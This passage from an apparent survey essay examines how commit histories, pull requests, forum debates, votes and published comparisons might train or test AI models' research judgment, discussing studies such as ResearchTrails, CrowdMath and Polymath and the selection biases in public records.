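| Opus 4.8, after reading arguments from three leading models | 69.4% |
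| GPT-5, with 5 minutes of pilot experiments | 78.5% |
| GPT-5, with 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| GPT-5, with 4 hours | 84.0% |

Five minutes of experiments improved GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points, much more than combining the arguments of three models did. Evidently, much of what determines whether a program will do well is either missing from the text of its plan and code or missed by current models. Some of this is probably mundane, such as whether the code crashes or training is too slow. The padding team's afternoon experiment similarly answers a question that reading more papers might not.

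This does not set a fixed limit on judging from text, because nobody trained the preference models on past outcomes, and such training helped considerably in the idea-comparison studies. The kind of text also matters. When a model's reasoning cited at least five scores from earlier runs on the same task, its choice was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% when it cited none. The choices with cited scores may have been easier, but results from the same problem would plausibly help more than general knowledge of the field.

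A forecast can also combine text with the beginning of a real run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave models the early part of several training runs and a description of how they differed. In tests on pretraining runs, a model chose which run to continue after a fifth of the training budget, and its choices ended close to the best available result. Keeping the runs that were ahead at that point took considerably more compute to do as well. The forecasts had no such advantage for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning runs.

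### The advantage of the new method

The main objection to learning from published comparisons is that they usually favour the new method. Authors tend to publish a method because it beat the older ones, so a model could score well just by picking whichever idea looks newer. The labels may also be misleading, because authors may spend weeks tuning their own method but run the older one with its standard settings.

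The leaderboard data show how much the first problem could matter. In the test set of Mule and colleagues, the newer idea won in 482 pairs and the older one in 185, while in the other 202 pairs both ideas were from the same year. Always picking the newer idea, and guessing at random when the years match, would score about 67%, which is better than GPT-5's 61.1% and not far below the 71.4% of the model that reasoned coherently.

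Mule and colleagues removed dates and names from the descriptions, but a method's components can still reveal its age. Their answer-only model was right on 84.9% of pairs where the newer idea won and 69.7% of pairs where the older one did. The model therefore seems to rely partly on age, but it must also have learned something else, because a rule that always picked the newer idea would get every pair in the second group wrong. The model also scored 65.4% on pairs of ideas from the same year.

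Wen and colleagues split their test pairs similarly and report that accuracy was much the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas. Across the 289 they tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where following the shortcut would give the right answer and 68.5% where it would give the wrong one. The system may use some of these shortcuts, but no single one explains its results.

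Neither analysis can show whether the labels are fair. Wen and colleagues reduced the problem by summarising older methods from other papers and removing comparisons with obviously unfair settings, but they could not see how carefully each method had been tuned. Leaderboards avoid some of this bias because teams often submit their own best results. But an entry may win because it uses a larger model or more data, so Wen and colleagues compared methods only within a paper.

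Both abstracts in a BrainBench pair describe the same study, so neither has the advantage of a newer method. But the real results all come from published papers, so BrainBench cannot measure how well models predict the results of unpublished studies.

Fresh experiments answer the objection most directly. The 33 unpublished comparisons included ideas whether or not they worked, and the system was less accurate on them than on published ones. Some of its skill may depend on patterns in what gets published, or the gap may simply be due to the different topic and small sample. In half of cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes meant to worsen the score, so that improvement would not be the default.

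Foster and colleagues also used results from programs their agents had run, including the kind of poor results that papers usually omit. These labels are still biased, because the agents spent more time improving programs that scored well early, which gave those programs more chances to produce the best final result. A program with more potential that scored poorly early could therefore be labelled the worse choice.

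## Commit histories and code review

A results table shows which method performed best, but seldom what the researchers tried before it. Much of that work happens in code, and most programmers keep their code in Git, a program that saves successive versions of a project. Each saved version, called a commit, has a date, an author and a short message describing the change. A diff between a commit and the one before it lists the lines that the programmer added and removed.

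On a shared project, programmers often work on a separate series of commits called a branch. They then open a pull request, a proposal to merge those commits into the main version. Colleagues can comment on particular lines of code, ask for changes, and accept or refuse the proposal. GitHub, a website where many researchers publish their code, keeps these requests and comments alongside the commits.

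### What a history shows

Suppose the team in the earlier example had chosen the new training method. It suspects that a model would learn more from long solutions if mistakes in the later steps counted for more. It therefore changes the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the model is during training. The diff might contain two lines:

```diff
- loss = mean(errors)
+ loss = mean(errors * later_step_weight)
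```

The full history has four commits.

| Commit message | What a reader can observe | What a reader can only guess | What is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add baseline" | The standard training script and its settings | Why the team chose this baseline | Other baselines it considered |
| "new loss" | Mistakes in later steps now count double | The team had seen models fail late in long solutions | The conversation or failed run that suggested the change |
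| "ablation" | A script that trains with and without the extra weight | The team doubted that the weight was helping | The scores from both runs |
| "revert loss" | The extra weight is gone | The ablation showed no benefit | The actual reason |

The four commits are consistent with several reasons for dropping the idea. The ablation result is the most obvious, but the new loss may have made training unstable on a larger model, or someone may have found the idea in another group's paper.

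A pull request might record what evidence a researcher expects before accepting a change. For example, a colleague might comment on a commit, "Does this still help if the baseline trains for as long?" Peer reviewers make similar comments, but usually months later, when the team has less time to act on them.

### From commits to research decisions

In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) extracted a dataset of such histories, ResearchTrails, from research repositories. (This is a different group from Gong, Li and Zhou, who studied journal tiers.) They began with about 15,200 papers from the 2022 to 2025 NeurIPS conferences and found a matching repository for about 5,000. They kept only repositories with at least five commits before the paper appeared online, the first of them at least 30 days before. After some smaller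 filters, 677 remained.

Extraction then takes four steps:

1. A program stores each repository's code changes in order, up to the end of the month in which the paper appeared. It keeps the code in notebooks (files that mix code with its output) but discards the output. For logs and saved models, it keeps only details such as the file's name.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reads the changes in batches, along with the paper's title and abstract and the decisions found so far. It classifies each commit as irrelevant to the research, as support for or a revision of an earlier decision, or as the start of a new one. If a commit is unclear, the model can leave it open until later commits explain it.
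3. The model labels each decision as a change to the method, an experiment or an ablation. It also labels what became of the decision: the team retained it, replaced it with a later decision, or abandoned it.
4. A program checks that every commit, file and code excerpt the model cited really exists, and rejects any decision without valid evidence.

This procedure should extract three decisions from the invented history: the baseline, the new loss and the ablation. The final commit would change the label on the new loss to "abandoned" rather than add a fourth decision. The researchers would discard the project because they require at least five decisions.

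The finished dataset has 13,271 decisions from 599 projects, with a median of 15 per project. About half are experiments, 39% are changes to the method and 9% are ablations. The model classified 57% of commits as irrelevant. Teams later replaced 12.1% of the decisions and abandoned 11.5%. These roughly 3,100 decisions are the dataset's main advantage over published papers.

One of the projects adjusts a trained network by changing its activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. The team introduced its first formula on 6 September 2024, replaced it four days later, and replaced the second on 25 November. In between, it tried training on noisy images, changed the kind of noise after a few days, and eventually dropped the idea.

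The automatic checks show that the cited code exists, but not that the model grouped the commits correctly or identified the purpose of each change. Gong, Gu and colleagues report no comparison with human readers of the same histories. Asking the developers of a few dozen projects to correct the trajectories of their own work would have been a good test.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-6 Astra, look for patterns that recur across projects. One is to build a small, simple problem when several mechanisms could explain an effect, much as in the padding experiment. Others are to write a desired property directly into the training objective, and to try a different measurement before concluding that a model has failed to represent something. Several patterns favour diagnosing a problem over trying another method.

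The advice is sensible, but GPT-6 Astra could probably have given it without reading any commits. The researchers do not report whether projects that followed a pattern turned out better than those that did not.

### Comparing a model's next step with the authors'

To test whether models can learn anything from the trajectories, Gong, Gu and colleagues gave a model the first one, two or three decisions of a project and asked it to propose the next one. A second model scored the proposal out of four by comparing it with what the project's authors did. It gave up to two points for acting on the same part of the project and up to two for taking the same kind of action. Details did not count, so a proposal to set the batch size to 128 would get full marks if the project's authors had set it to 32.

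Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, made the predictions for 134 projects, with help drawn from 19 others. Some versions were given the trajectories of those 19 projects as examples, or demonstrations. Others were given a skill, a reusable guide that Claude Opus 5 wrote from either the trajectories or the final papers. The scores below are averages over the three lengths of history.

| Help given to the model | Score from GPT-5.6 Sol | Score from Claude Opus 5 |
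|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.55 |
| All 19 trajectories | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| Two trajectories chosen at random | 1.24 | 1.47 |
| The two most relevant trajectories | 1.44 | 1.66 |
| Guide from final papers | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| Guide from trajectories with the order shuffled | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Guide from trajectories in the true order | 1.62 | 1.83 |

The guide based on ordered decisions beat the guide based on final papers by 0.29 points with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge and by 0.26 with Opus 5. The two most relevant demonstrations also beat the paper-based guide by about 0.1 on average, but they did worse than that guide when the model saw only one earlier decision. Two random demonstrations were worse than no help. The benefit therefore depends on how the model receives the histories.

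The shuffled guide is the most informative comparison because it came from the same decisions but lost nearly all of the advantage. So the order of the decisions contains information that a list does not. The rules in the original guide suggest what kind of information this is. The model should list what a project already has (a method, data, a way to measure results) and predict the missing piece. If no rule applies, it should predict another change to whatever the team worked on last. These rules are useful for forecasting how a repository will grow, but they would teach little to a researcher who asked what to do next.

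The guide also tells the model to name the part and the action but keep the details general, which is what the scoring rewards. The scores are also low in absolute terms. To check the judges, the researchers had Opus 5 write decisions deliberately different from the authors' but in the same broad area. GPT-5.6 Sol gave these an average of 2.39, compared with 1.62 for predictions made with the best guide.

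The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol skills based on the recurring patterns and asked it for research advice. In the two exchanges they present, it moved from suggesting a fix to suggesting a test to find which component was at fault. That is closer to research judgment than a matching score is, but two chosen examples cannot show how often this change occurs.

### Training on ordered decisions

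Gong, Gu and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 125 trajectories. They fine-tuned it to reproduce the next decision and used reinforcement learning to reward proposals that scored well when compared with the authors' real choice.

| Stage | Score from GPT-5.6 Sol | Score from Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.20 | 1.33 |
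| After reinforcement learning | 1.51 | 1.64 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also supplied the rewards, so the model might have learned that judge's preferences. The similar gain with Opus 5 makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but two language models can share a preference.

These results show that training on trajectories works, but not that it works better than training on papers. The researchers did not train a comparison model on final outcomes or shuffled decisions. Their only evidence that ordered histories add something beyond papers comes from the demonstrations and written guides.

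The training also ignores the most interesting labels, which are whether researchers kept or abandoned each decision. It rewards a proposal only for how closely it matches the researchers' next decision, even if they abandoned that decision a week later. A model trained this way learns what researchers tend to do next, including their false starts. A simple alternative would be to reward only matches with decisions that lasted, though a team may keep a poor choice or abandon a good one.

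### How much agreement with authors means

Authors' choices of what to research next are not the only reasonable ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, used the future-work statements in papers to test how models make this choice. They gave eight models a project's goal and results and asked which of two directions it should pursue next. The project's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. The test had 80 pairs from 19 papers, and each model saw every pair in both orders.

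The models chose the authors' direction in both orders 45.0% to 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They chose the other direction in both orders 15.0% to 36.2% of the time. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the alternative, so many of these disagreements were not specific to one model. The models often preferred testing a result at larger scale or in more settings.

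In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction in 61% of 95 answers, where guessing would give 50%. They saw each pair in only one order, so their result can't be compared with the models', but it suggests that many of the alternatives appealed to people too. Always choosing the direction more similar to the project description would have matched the authors' choice in 80% of pairs, more often than any model did. A model can therefore score well by staying close to the existing work, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean bad judgment.

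Commit histories show what authors spent time on, which is one advantage over future-work sections. Those sections contain what authors were willing to recommend in public, perhaps to somebody else.

### Training on ordinary software

Research repositories with usable histories number in the hundreds, but ordinary software projects have produced millions of commits and pull requests, which researchers have been using for several years to train models. CommitPack (2023) collected commits, whose messages can serve as instructions for changing the old code into the new. Its filtered version has about 742,000 examples in 277 programming and markup languages. SWE-RL (2025) used reinforcement learning on pull requests to train a model to reproduce developers' changes.

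Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this at a larger scale in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*. They collected 16.4 million pull requests and rejected more than 80% of them. About 38% changed none of the main source code, 25% seemed to come from automated accounts, and 24.5% were never approved or never merged into the main version. Many had more than one of these defects. Two million remained after the team also limited the size of changes and the number from any one project.

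They rewrote each diff as exact search-and-replace instructions and checked that these reproduced the final code. They also added the text of linked issues (the public bug reports or requests that a pull request addresses), because programmers often write only "Fixes #123".

They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this data and fine-tuned it to find the right file, find the right lines and write a fix. They evaluated it mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, using automated tests to check whether each fix worked.

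| Training before the final fine-tuning | Right file found | Right lines found | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 46.6% | 17.6% |
| Pull requests prepared by an older method | 77.7% | 48.4% | 20.4% |
| Cleaned pull requests | 80.7% | 52.2% | 30.6% |

Much of the gain is editing skill. When Zhu and colleagues trained on Python alone, the model solved 27.8% of problems. Replacing the search-and-replace instructions with ordinary diffs lowered this to 24.4%, and removing the linked issues, which state the problem more fully, lowered it to 25.7%. The edit format therefore mattered somewhat more than the linked issues.

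Some of the rest is engineering judgment. Finding the right file among thousands requires a sense of how a project fits together. Judgment also includes knowing what not to change. In the final fine-tuning, the researchers mixed in irrelevant files and taught the model to leave them alone, which raised the share of problems solved from 27.4% to 30.6%.

None of this tests research judgment. SWE-bench gives the model a problem somebody has already chosen, and the tests define success in advance. The padding team had to decide which question was worth a year of work and what result would answer it. A model could get very good at fixing faults without learning to make either decision.

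The cleaning also removed some of the best evidence of judgment by dropping unapproved pull requests. Maintainers reject some of these because the feature is not worth having or the approach is wrong. Others fail for reasons unrelated to their merit, such as an author losing interest, so a researcher who wanted to use the rejections would have to separate the two. Dropping all of them makes sense when the aim is to teach correct edits.

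Review comments might help with this, because a reviewer can state what was wrong. Zhu and colleagues list a 2022 code review dataset with 534,000 examples from 1,161 repositories, and note that earlier work on pull requests mainly served tasks such as review. Neither they nor Gong, Gu and colleagues test whether learning from code review improves a model's choice of experiments. Only some comments would be useful training data for that purpose, such as a request for a fairer baseline but not a request for a clearer variable name.

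### What repositories lose

The most common defect is a missing commit history. *Paper2Code* (2025) found GitHub links in the abstracts of only 19.5% of papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences in 2024. That undercounts shared code, since Gong, Gu and colleagues also searched the main text and found repositories for about a third of the papers they studied. But many teams that share code work in private and upload it all at once when the paper comes out. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) describes such one-time releases as "very common".

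Most of the repositories considered for ResearchTrails had little commit history from before publication. Of the roughly 5,000 papers with a matching repository, 53% had fewer than five commits before publication, and another 25% had histories that began less than 30 days before it. About 4% of the original papers yielded a trajectory. Teams that commit their work openly for months may have different habits from other teams, so these papers may not be typical.

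Even a long commit history can omit changes of mind. When programmers accept a pull request, they can squash it, which combines all its commits into one. If the team in the invented example squashed its four commits, the new loss and its removal would cancel out, leaving a baseline and a script that tests a loss function the project does not contain. ResearchTrails recovers some of this detail by including the separate commits of merged pull requests where GitHub links them to the main history. But it covers only the main version, so it misses ideas that researchers tried on a branch and never merged. The true share of abandoned decisions is therefore probably higher than 11.5%.

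Commit messages are the obvious place to explain the reasons for a change, but programmers often leave those reasons out. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined about 1,600 messages from five popular Java projects and found that around 44% failed to explain what had changed, why, or both. The standard was fairly lenient, since it accepted a link to an issue as an explanation and excused trivial changes such as typo fixes. The paper also cites an earlier study of more than 23,000 projects in which 14% of messages were empty and only 10% contained ordinary descriptive sentences. A small research team with a deadline seems unlikely to write more informative messages.

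A model can write a missing commit message from the diff, but the diff mostly shows what changed, not why. Tian and colleagues write that the intent "only exists in a developer's mind until it is written". Reasons that a model adds later are guesses, and training another model on them would teach it to guess the same way.

To guard against this, Gong, Gu and colleagues instructed the annotating model never to invent intentions, failed experiments or observations, and not to treat the paper's abstract as evidence. But the model's input still included the abstract, which describes the ideas that survived, and this could affect which commits the model classified as relevant.

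The summaries that accompany the trajectories also contain interpretation. The summary of the activation-function project calls several dropped experiments "unproductive", including a test on an older type of image network. The listed decisions show only that the team replaced that test with one on a newer type. The older network may have given poor results, or good ones that the team thought would no longer interest readers, or the team may have run short of computing time.

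The results would often show which explanation was right, but ResearchTrails leaves most of them out. Its first step discards notebook outputs and log contents, which keeps the data manageable but removes what the researchers were probably looking at when they chose the next step. For the invented history, the data would include the ablation script and the reverted loss but not the two scores that connect them. A model could learn that a revert often follows an ablation, but not how small a difference in scores should persuade a team to abandon a change.

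Future records could include the scores behind each decision. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) released logs of experiments run by language models. The logs mark each trial as kept, discarded or failed and include the measurements that the decision rule used. Most repositories don't connect decisions to scores in this way, but the decisions in these logs follow a rule set in advance. To create similar records of human research, researchers would have to save the scores alongside the code as they work.

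## Issue threads and forum debates

An issue thread might show why a team dropped its new loss function, which a commit labelled "revert loss" does not. Suppose a student reports in an issue on 3 March that training with the new loss becomes unstable on a larger model. A colleague suggests smaller training steps, and the student replies that she tried this in January and lost most of the benefit. The colleague then blames a fault in the data. On 9 March he reports that the data are fine, and they agree that the gain is too small to justify more work.

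The thread records a rejected option, the reason for rejecting it, and a mistaken guess that its author later gave up. The dates also show that the colleague blamed the data before he knew the answer. Researchers writing a paper, by contrast, explain their choices after seeing the results.

### A mathematics thread from question to result

Real threads state some judgments and only imply others. *CrowdMath* (Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues, 2026) collects discussions from a programme in which school and university students, guided by mentors, work on unsolved problems in a public forum. One problem from 2020 concerned networks in which k is the smallest number of landmarks that can identify every point by its distances to them. The goal was to find the largest n for which such a network can contain an n-dimensional cube.

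The discussion began with a hint that 2^n must be less than (n + 1)^k. The cube has 2^n corners, and their distances to any one landmark take at most n + 1 different values, so k landmarks can distinguish at most (n + 1)^k corners. In the next post, someone asked whether n grows in proportion to k log k. In a later post, someone gave an upper bound of 3k log₂ k and a lower bound of half of k log₂ k, and asked for the exact multiplier. Another participant asked how the lower bound worked, and the reply cited a 1966 paper.

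The participants stated where to start and which question remained open. They only implied that it was worth settling the growth rate before the multiplier, and that bounds differing by a factor of six were already worth posting. A model might learn this order of work from many similar threads, even if nobody explains it.

The published version of this discussion omits the fifth post because Muckatira and colleagues kept only posts that contributed to a finished result. They acknowledge that this excludes false starts and abandoned ideas. Of their 164 discussions, 81 contain just one contributing post, so the dataset lacks much of what makes a discussion more informative than a paper.

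When tested on the discussions, six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, picked the real next post from four options 83% to 88% of the time. The wrong options came from other discussions, which made the task easier, and a program that only compared vocabulary scored 56%. In 38% of the roughly 70 errors, the model rejected the real post because the post changed direction, for example by opening a new subproblem or introducing an outside paper. Such posts often require the most research judgment.

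The models were much worse at recognising what a post had achieved. When they sorted 275 posts into partial progress, completed results, mistaken proofs and discoveries of mistakes, they were right 29% to 39% of the time. Always answering "completed result" would have been right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 would have been 0.19, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 for the models.

The models often erred by calling a completed result partial progress because it did not solve the whole problem, although the label required only a self-contained finding. In other cases they called a completed result mistaken, usually naming a specific error. About 55% of the results they rejected this way came from discussions that led to published papers, compared with 54% of all discussions, so the models seem to have been about as likely to reject published results as unpublished ones.

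### Research conducted in public

The fullest public record of this kind is the Polymath project. In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help him solve a research problem in the comments. The problem, as Nielsen explains in *Introduction to the Polymath Project*, concerns strings of symbols. The symbols 1, 2 and 3 form nine strings of length two, which can be arranged like the squares of a noughts-and-crosses board. Replacing the x in "1x" with each symbol in turn gives the line 11, 12, 13. Replacing both x's in "xx" with the same symbol each time gives the line 11, 22, 33.

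You can choose at most six of the nine strings without completing a line. The density Hales-Jewett theorem concerns the largest number of strings of length n, made from k symbols, that you can choose without completing a line. If that number is c(n, k), then

c(n, k) / kⁿ → 0 as n grows

Any set containing a fixed share of the strings must contain a line once the strings are long enough. Mathematicians had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods from another field. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof for the case of three symbols.

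Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, reports that at the start of the project Gowers devoted a whole page to justifying his choice of problem. He would also have accepted an explanation of why his approach was unlikely to work. He asked participants not to go away and do calculations on paper, because he wanted them to show their thinking, but they did not always comply.

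Gowers's page is unusually good evidence of how a researcher chooses a problem, because he wrote it before he knew whether the project would succeed. Terence Tao, another leading participant, explained in a comment quoted in Healthy Algorithms' *Gowers's Polymath Experiment* (2009) that the theorem interested him because it implies several other deep theorems. But he wrote this after the group had probably found a proof, when it was easier to see the problem as a good choice.

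The group needed 37 days, during which 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, according to an article by Gowers and Nielsen excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). The group's argument covered the full theorem, not just the case of three symbols. The comments also show the project changing direction. Four days after the discussion opened, Tao started a separate discussion about short strings, which grew into a second project with its own paper.

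Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) reports that Gowers thought the record might be the first of its kind to be "complete with false starts, dead ends, etcetera". He explained that an approach that seems promising to one expert often looks obviously fruitless to another. When experts disagree in public, readers can see both the proposal and the objection, while the final paper may mention neither.

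In a smaller spin-off, people worked together on a competition problem, and their discussion gives some idea of how much a finished proof omits. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) found that only 24% of the discussion's 174 comments developed the final proof. Another 33% were examples, and the rest included conjectures and friendly remarks.

In a later Polymath project, researchers considered whether to give up an approach. The project concerned how many whole numbers up to N you can choose with no three evenly spaced. In a post on the polymath blog (2011), a participant explained that the obvious approach adapted an argument from a simpler setting but lost a little at every step. As a result, it could only show that the chosen share is at most roughly 1/√(log N), while a method by the mathematician Tom Sanders already gave the stronger limit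 of roughly 1/log N.

But Sanders's method left no clear way to use new ideas from Bateman and Katz, which had also motivated the project. The participant suggested on the polymath blog that the group examine whether the loss was necessary, even if that meant setting aside one of the two papers.

Polymath is a small and unusual sample. Six professional mathematicians did most of the work in the first project, and participants edited or removed some posts. Later projects had "varying degrees of success", according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014). That is an advantage for learning judgment, because the less successful attempts are public too. Still, 800 comments are far too few to teach a model much by themselves.

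### Advice and research journals

Some researchers write about their judgment directly. Many AI safety researchers post on the forum LessWrong and its companion site, the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's *Research Taste* topic page lists 30 posts, including "How I select alignment research projects" by Ethan Perez and colleagues (2024), "11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects" (2023) and Paul Christiano's "My research methodology" (2021).

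Posts like these count against the claim that researchers never explain how they choose, but general advice does not settle particular cases. The padding team could agree to prefer important questions and quick experiments and still not know how much importance to give up for a quicker experiment. People who write advice also know how their past projects turned out, so they may remember their reasons as better than they were.

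A research journal can avoid both problems if its author records each choice when making it. Few researchers publish one, though Thomas Kwa did on LessWrong in 2023. A model could learn more from many such journals than from many lists of rules, because each entry would give the reason for a particular choice, and later entries might show how the choice turned out.

### How votes become training labels

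Forum votes are much more plentiful than written reasons. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used them in a stage of training called preference model pretraining. They built millions of pairs of texts, each with a better and a worse member, from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits. A preference model gives each text a score, and training lowers this penalty:

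penalty = log(1 + exp(score of worse text − score of better text))

If the better text scores two points higher, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13.

This stage came between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on a small set of human preferences. It helped large models learn from as few as 500 preference pairs, even on tasks unlike the forum data, such as judging summaries or answering ethical questions. None of the tasks tested research judgment.

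Askell and colleagues got better results when they replaced direct comparison of two texts with a labeling task. The model learned to score the better text higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and the reverse for the worse text. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning on 500 pairs by about 5 percentage points on average. They suspect that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn some of them before it can do a new task. Votes may therefore teach a rough distinction between good and bad writing that is more widely useful than the exact order of popularity.

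The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, includes a correction for the timing of Reddit comments. Older comments have had longer to collect votes, so the dataset counts the more popular of two comments as better only if it is the newer one. This removes the advantage of being early, but the later commenter may have borrowed from the earlier comment. The rule also does not correct for readers preferring views they already hold.

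### Whether votes track being right

There is some evidence that training on votes can make a model less accurate. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained a small model to predict whether a Reddit comment would reach at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. It was right 71% of the time. They then used its predictions to reward other models for their replies. The rewarded models became better at recognising humour, but their factual accuracy fell in every condition, even when they were trained on ordinary chat data and no Reddit text, so the cause seems to be what the votes reward.

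Scott and Roberts used general Reddit conversations and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and readers of a research forum may reward accuracy more than Reddit users do. Their findings on timing and reputation are likely to apply more widely. Earlier work had found that a comment's timing and its author's history were strong predictors of its popularity. When Scott and Roberts added this kind of background information, the model predicted votes better but was less useful for training other models. Part of a comment's score evidently reflects these circumstances rather than what the comment says.

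Exposure affects scores on research forums too. Perez's "Tips for Empirical Alignment Research" had 182 points on LessWrong more than a year after he posted it, and later reached 206. By then, his post on selecting projects had 37 points, though it is about as long and appeared six weeks after the tips. Differences in age and lead author can hardly explain that gap. The tips may be better, or useful to more people.

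Reputation is harder to interpret. On MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, votes on a user's posts add up to a public reputation (*What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, 2013). Voters may favour well-known names, but mathematicians with high reputations are probably also right more often. A model that learns to give their posts more weight might become more accurate on routine questions but miss a good objection from a newcomer.

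Other people's reactions to a comment can also be less informative than the comment itself. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues tried to predict which Polymath comments participants had marked as highlights. Their programs did better with features of the comment than with features of the discussion around it, and the best programs did about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. This suggests that a comment's text holds some evidence of its importance, though the highlights are also participants' opinions.

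An accepted answer on Stack Exchange shows only that the person who asked was satisfied, not that the answer is correct. Even careful public labels can be wrong. As of 31 October 2025, a website that tracks 1,105 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős listed 685 as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. In practice, "open" roughly meant that at least one mathematician had searched for a solution and not found it.

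Corrections may be better training labels than votes. Martin and Pease found that participants acknowledged an error in 37% of a sample of MathOverflow discussions. When someone points out a mistake and the person who made it agrees, the exchange gives a model an example of a faulty argument, a good objection and the evidence that changed someone's mind. The person could still be wrong to concede, but has little reason to do so just to be agreeable.

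No published study appears to have trained a model on research forums and then measured its research judgment. Tong and colleagues trained on citations and Gong and colleagues on journal tiers, while the models trained on votes were tested on general language ability. It is therefore unknown whether training on forum discussions would improve a model's research choices, or whether forum votes predict which side of a scientific dispute is right.

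Researchers could test a model's research judgment on debates whose outcome is already known. In 2010, for example, a paper claimed to prove that P ≠ NP, one of the main unsolved problems in computer science, and the claim looked plausible. Experts examined it on blogs, and the author soon withdrew it. Researchers could collect many such disputes, give a model only the comments posted before the outcome was clear, and ask it which objections would hold up. On forums with dated votes, they could compare the model's answers with the comments that were most popular at the time.

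## What public records leave out

Public research records are selective. Even a complete archive of forum debates would cover only the ideas somebody chose to discuss. Researchers drop many failed ideas without reporting them, seldom describe the limits they worked under, and settle many questions in private. Labels such as citation counts also merge the opinions of people who disagree.

### Abandoned and untried ideas

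Suppose researchers in a field run 100 pilot experiments of type A and 10 of type B, and 20 of the A pilots and five of the B pilots succeed. If the researchers publish only their successes, the literature contains four times as many papers on A as on B, although B works 50% of the time and A only 20%. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by recording only some cases.

A model that learns to predict what researchers publish would suggest A four times as often as B. Results tables would not correct the mistake, because every published pilot succeeded. The training data would need to include the number of pilots of each type that researchers ran, or at least some of the failures.

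| What becomes public | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Every pilot | 20 of 100 (20%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Successes only | 20 of 20 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Successes and a fifth of all failures | 20 of 36 (56%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Successes, 5% of A's failures and 40% of B's | 20 of 24 (83%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |

When a fifth of all failures become public, both success rates look too high, but B correctly ranks first. The ranking is correct whatever share of failures becomes public, provided the share is the same for both types, because the odds of success in the record equal the true odds divided by that share. The last row shows what can happen when the share differs. Perhaps nobody wants to read about another failure of a popular method, while B is unusual enough for its failures to attract interest.

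*Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that publication bias is a fault in training data because a literature with few failed experiments teaches a model too little about when to reject a hypothesis. There is some evidence that failures are useful for training. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed chemical syntheses. The model then did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds.

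The same paper cites Ding and Li (2025), who found that language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. It attributes this to the absence of failures from the training text. That is plausible, but a model might also persist with a bad hypothesis for other reasons, such as a tendency to accept the assumptions in its prompt.

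Rejected submissions fill in part of the record, but some conferences release far more of them than others. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the papers with public reviews at two conferences. They found 3,703 accepted and 6,794 rejected papers for ICLR 2025, but 4,033 accepted and only 201 rejected papers for NeurIPS 2024. Accepted papers therefore made up 95% of the public NeurIPS sample, although the conference rejects most submissions.

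Rejected papers, however, show more about what reviewers dislike than about which ideas fail, because researchers thought the work was good enough to submit. Reverted commits are closer to a record of the missing pilot experiments, but squashed histories hide many reverts, and those that remain visible rarely include the scores that explain them.

Researchers could also publish their failures deliberately. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues for this but accepts that each field would first have to decide what makes a failure report useful. A note that the padding effect disappeared in two of five runs is useful only if it also states the model, the data and the amount of padding. Researchers would also need a reason to spend time writing such reports.

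None of these records contains the results of experiments nobody ran. Where experiments are quick, a program can run the rejected options, as Foster and colleagues did when they tested every candidate their agent had written. Nobody can do the same for the research problems a field passed over, because each might take years.

Even a complete list of successes and failures would not show whether researchers were wrong to prefer A. If a B pilot costs three times as much as an A pilot, the same budget could produce more successes with A. To judge the choice, a model needs information about what the researchers could afford.

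### Reasons and constraints

Suppose a group runs a small experiment on eight GPUs. It may have chosen that experiment because a small test would be informative, or because it had only eight GPUs. The paper would probably look the same in either case.

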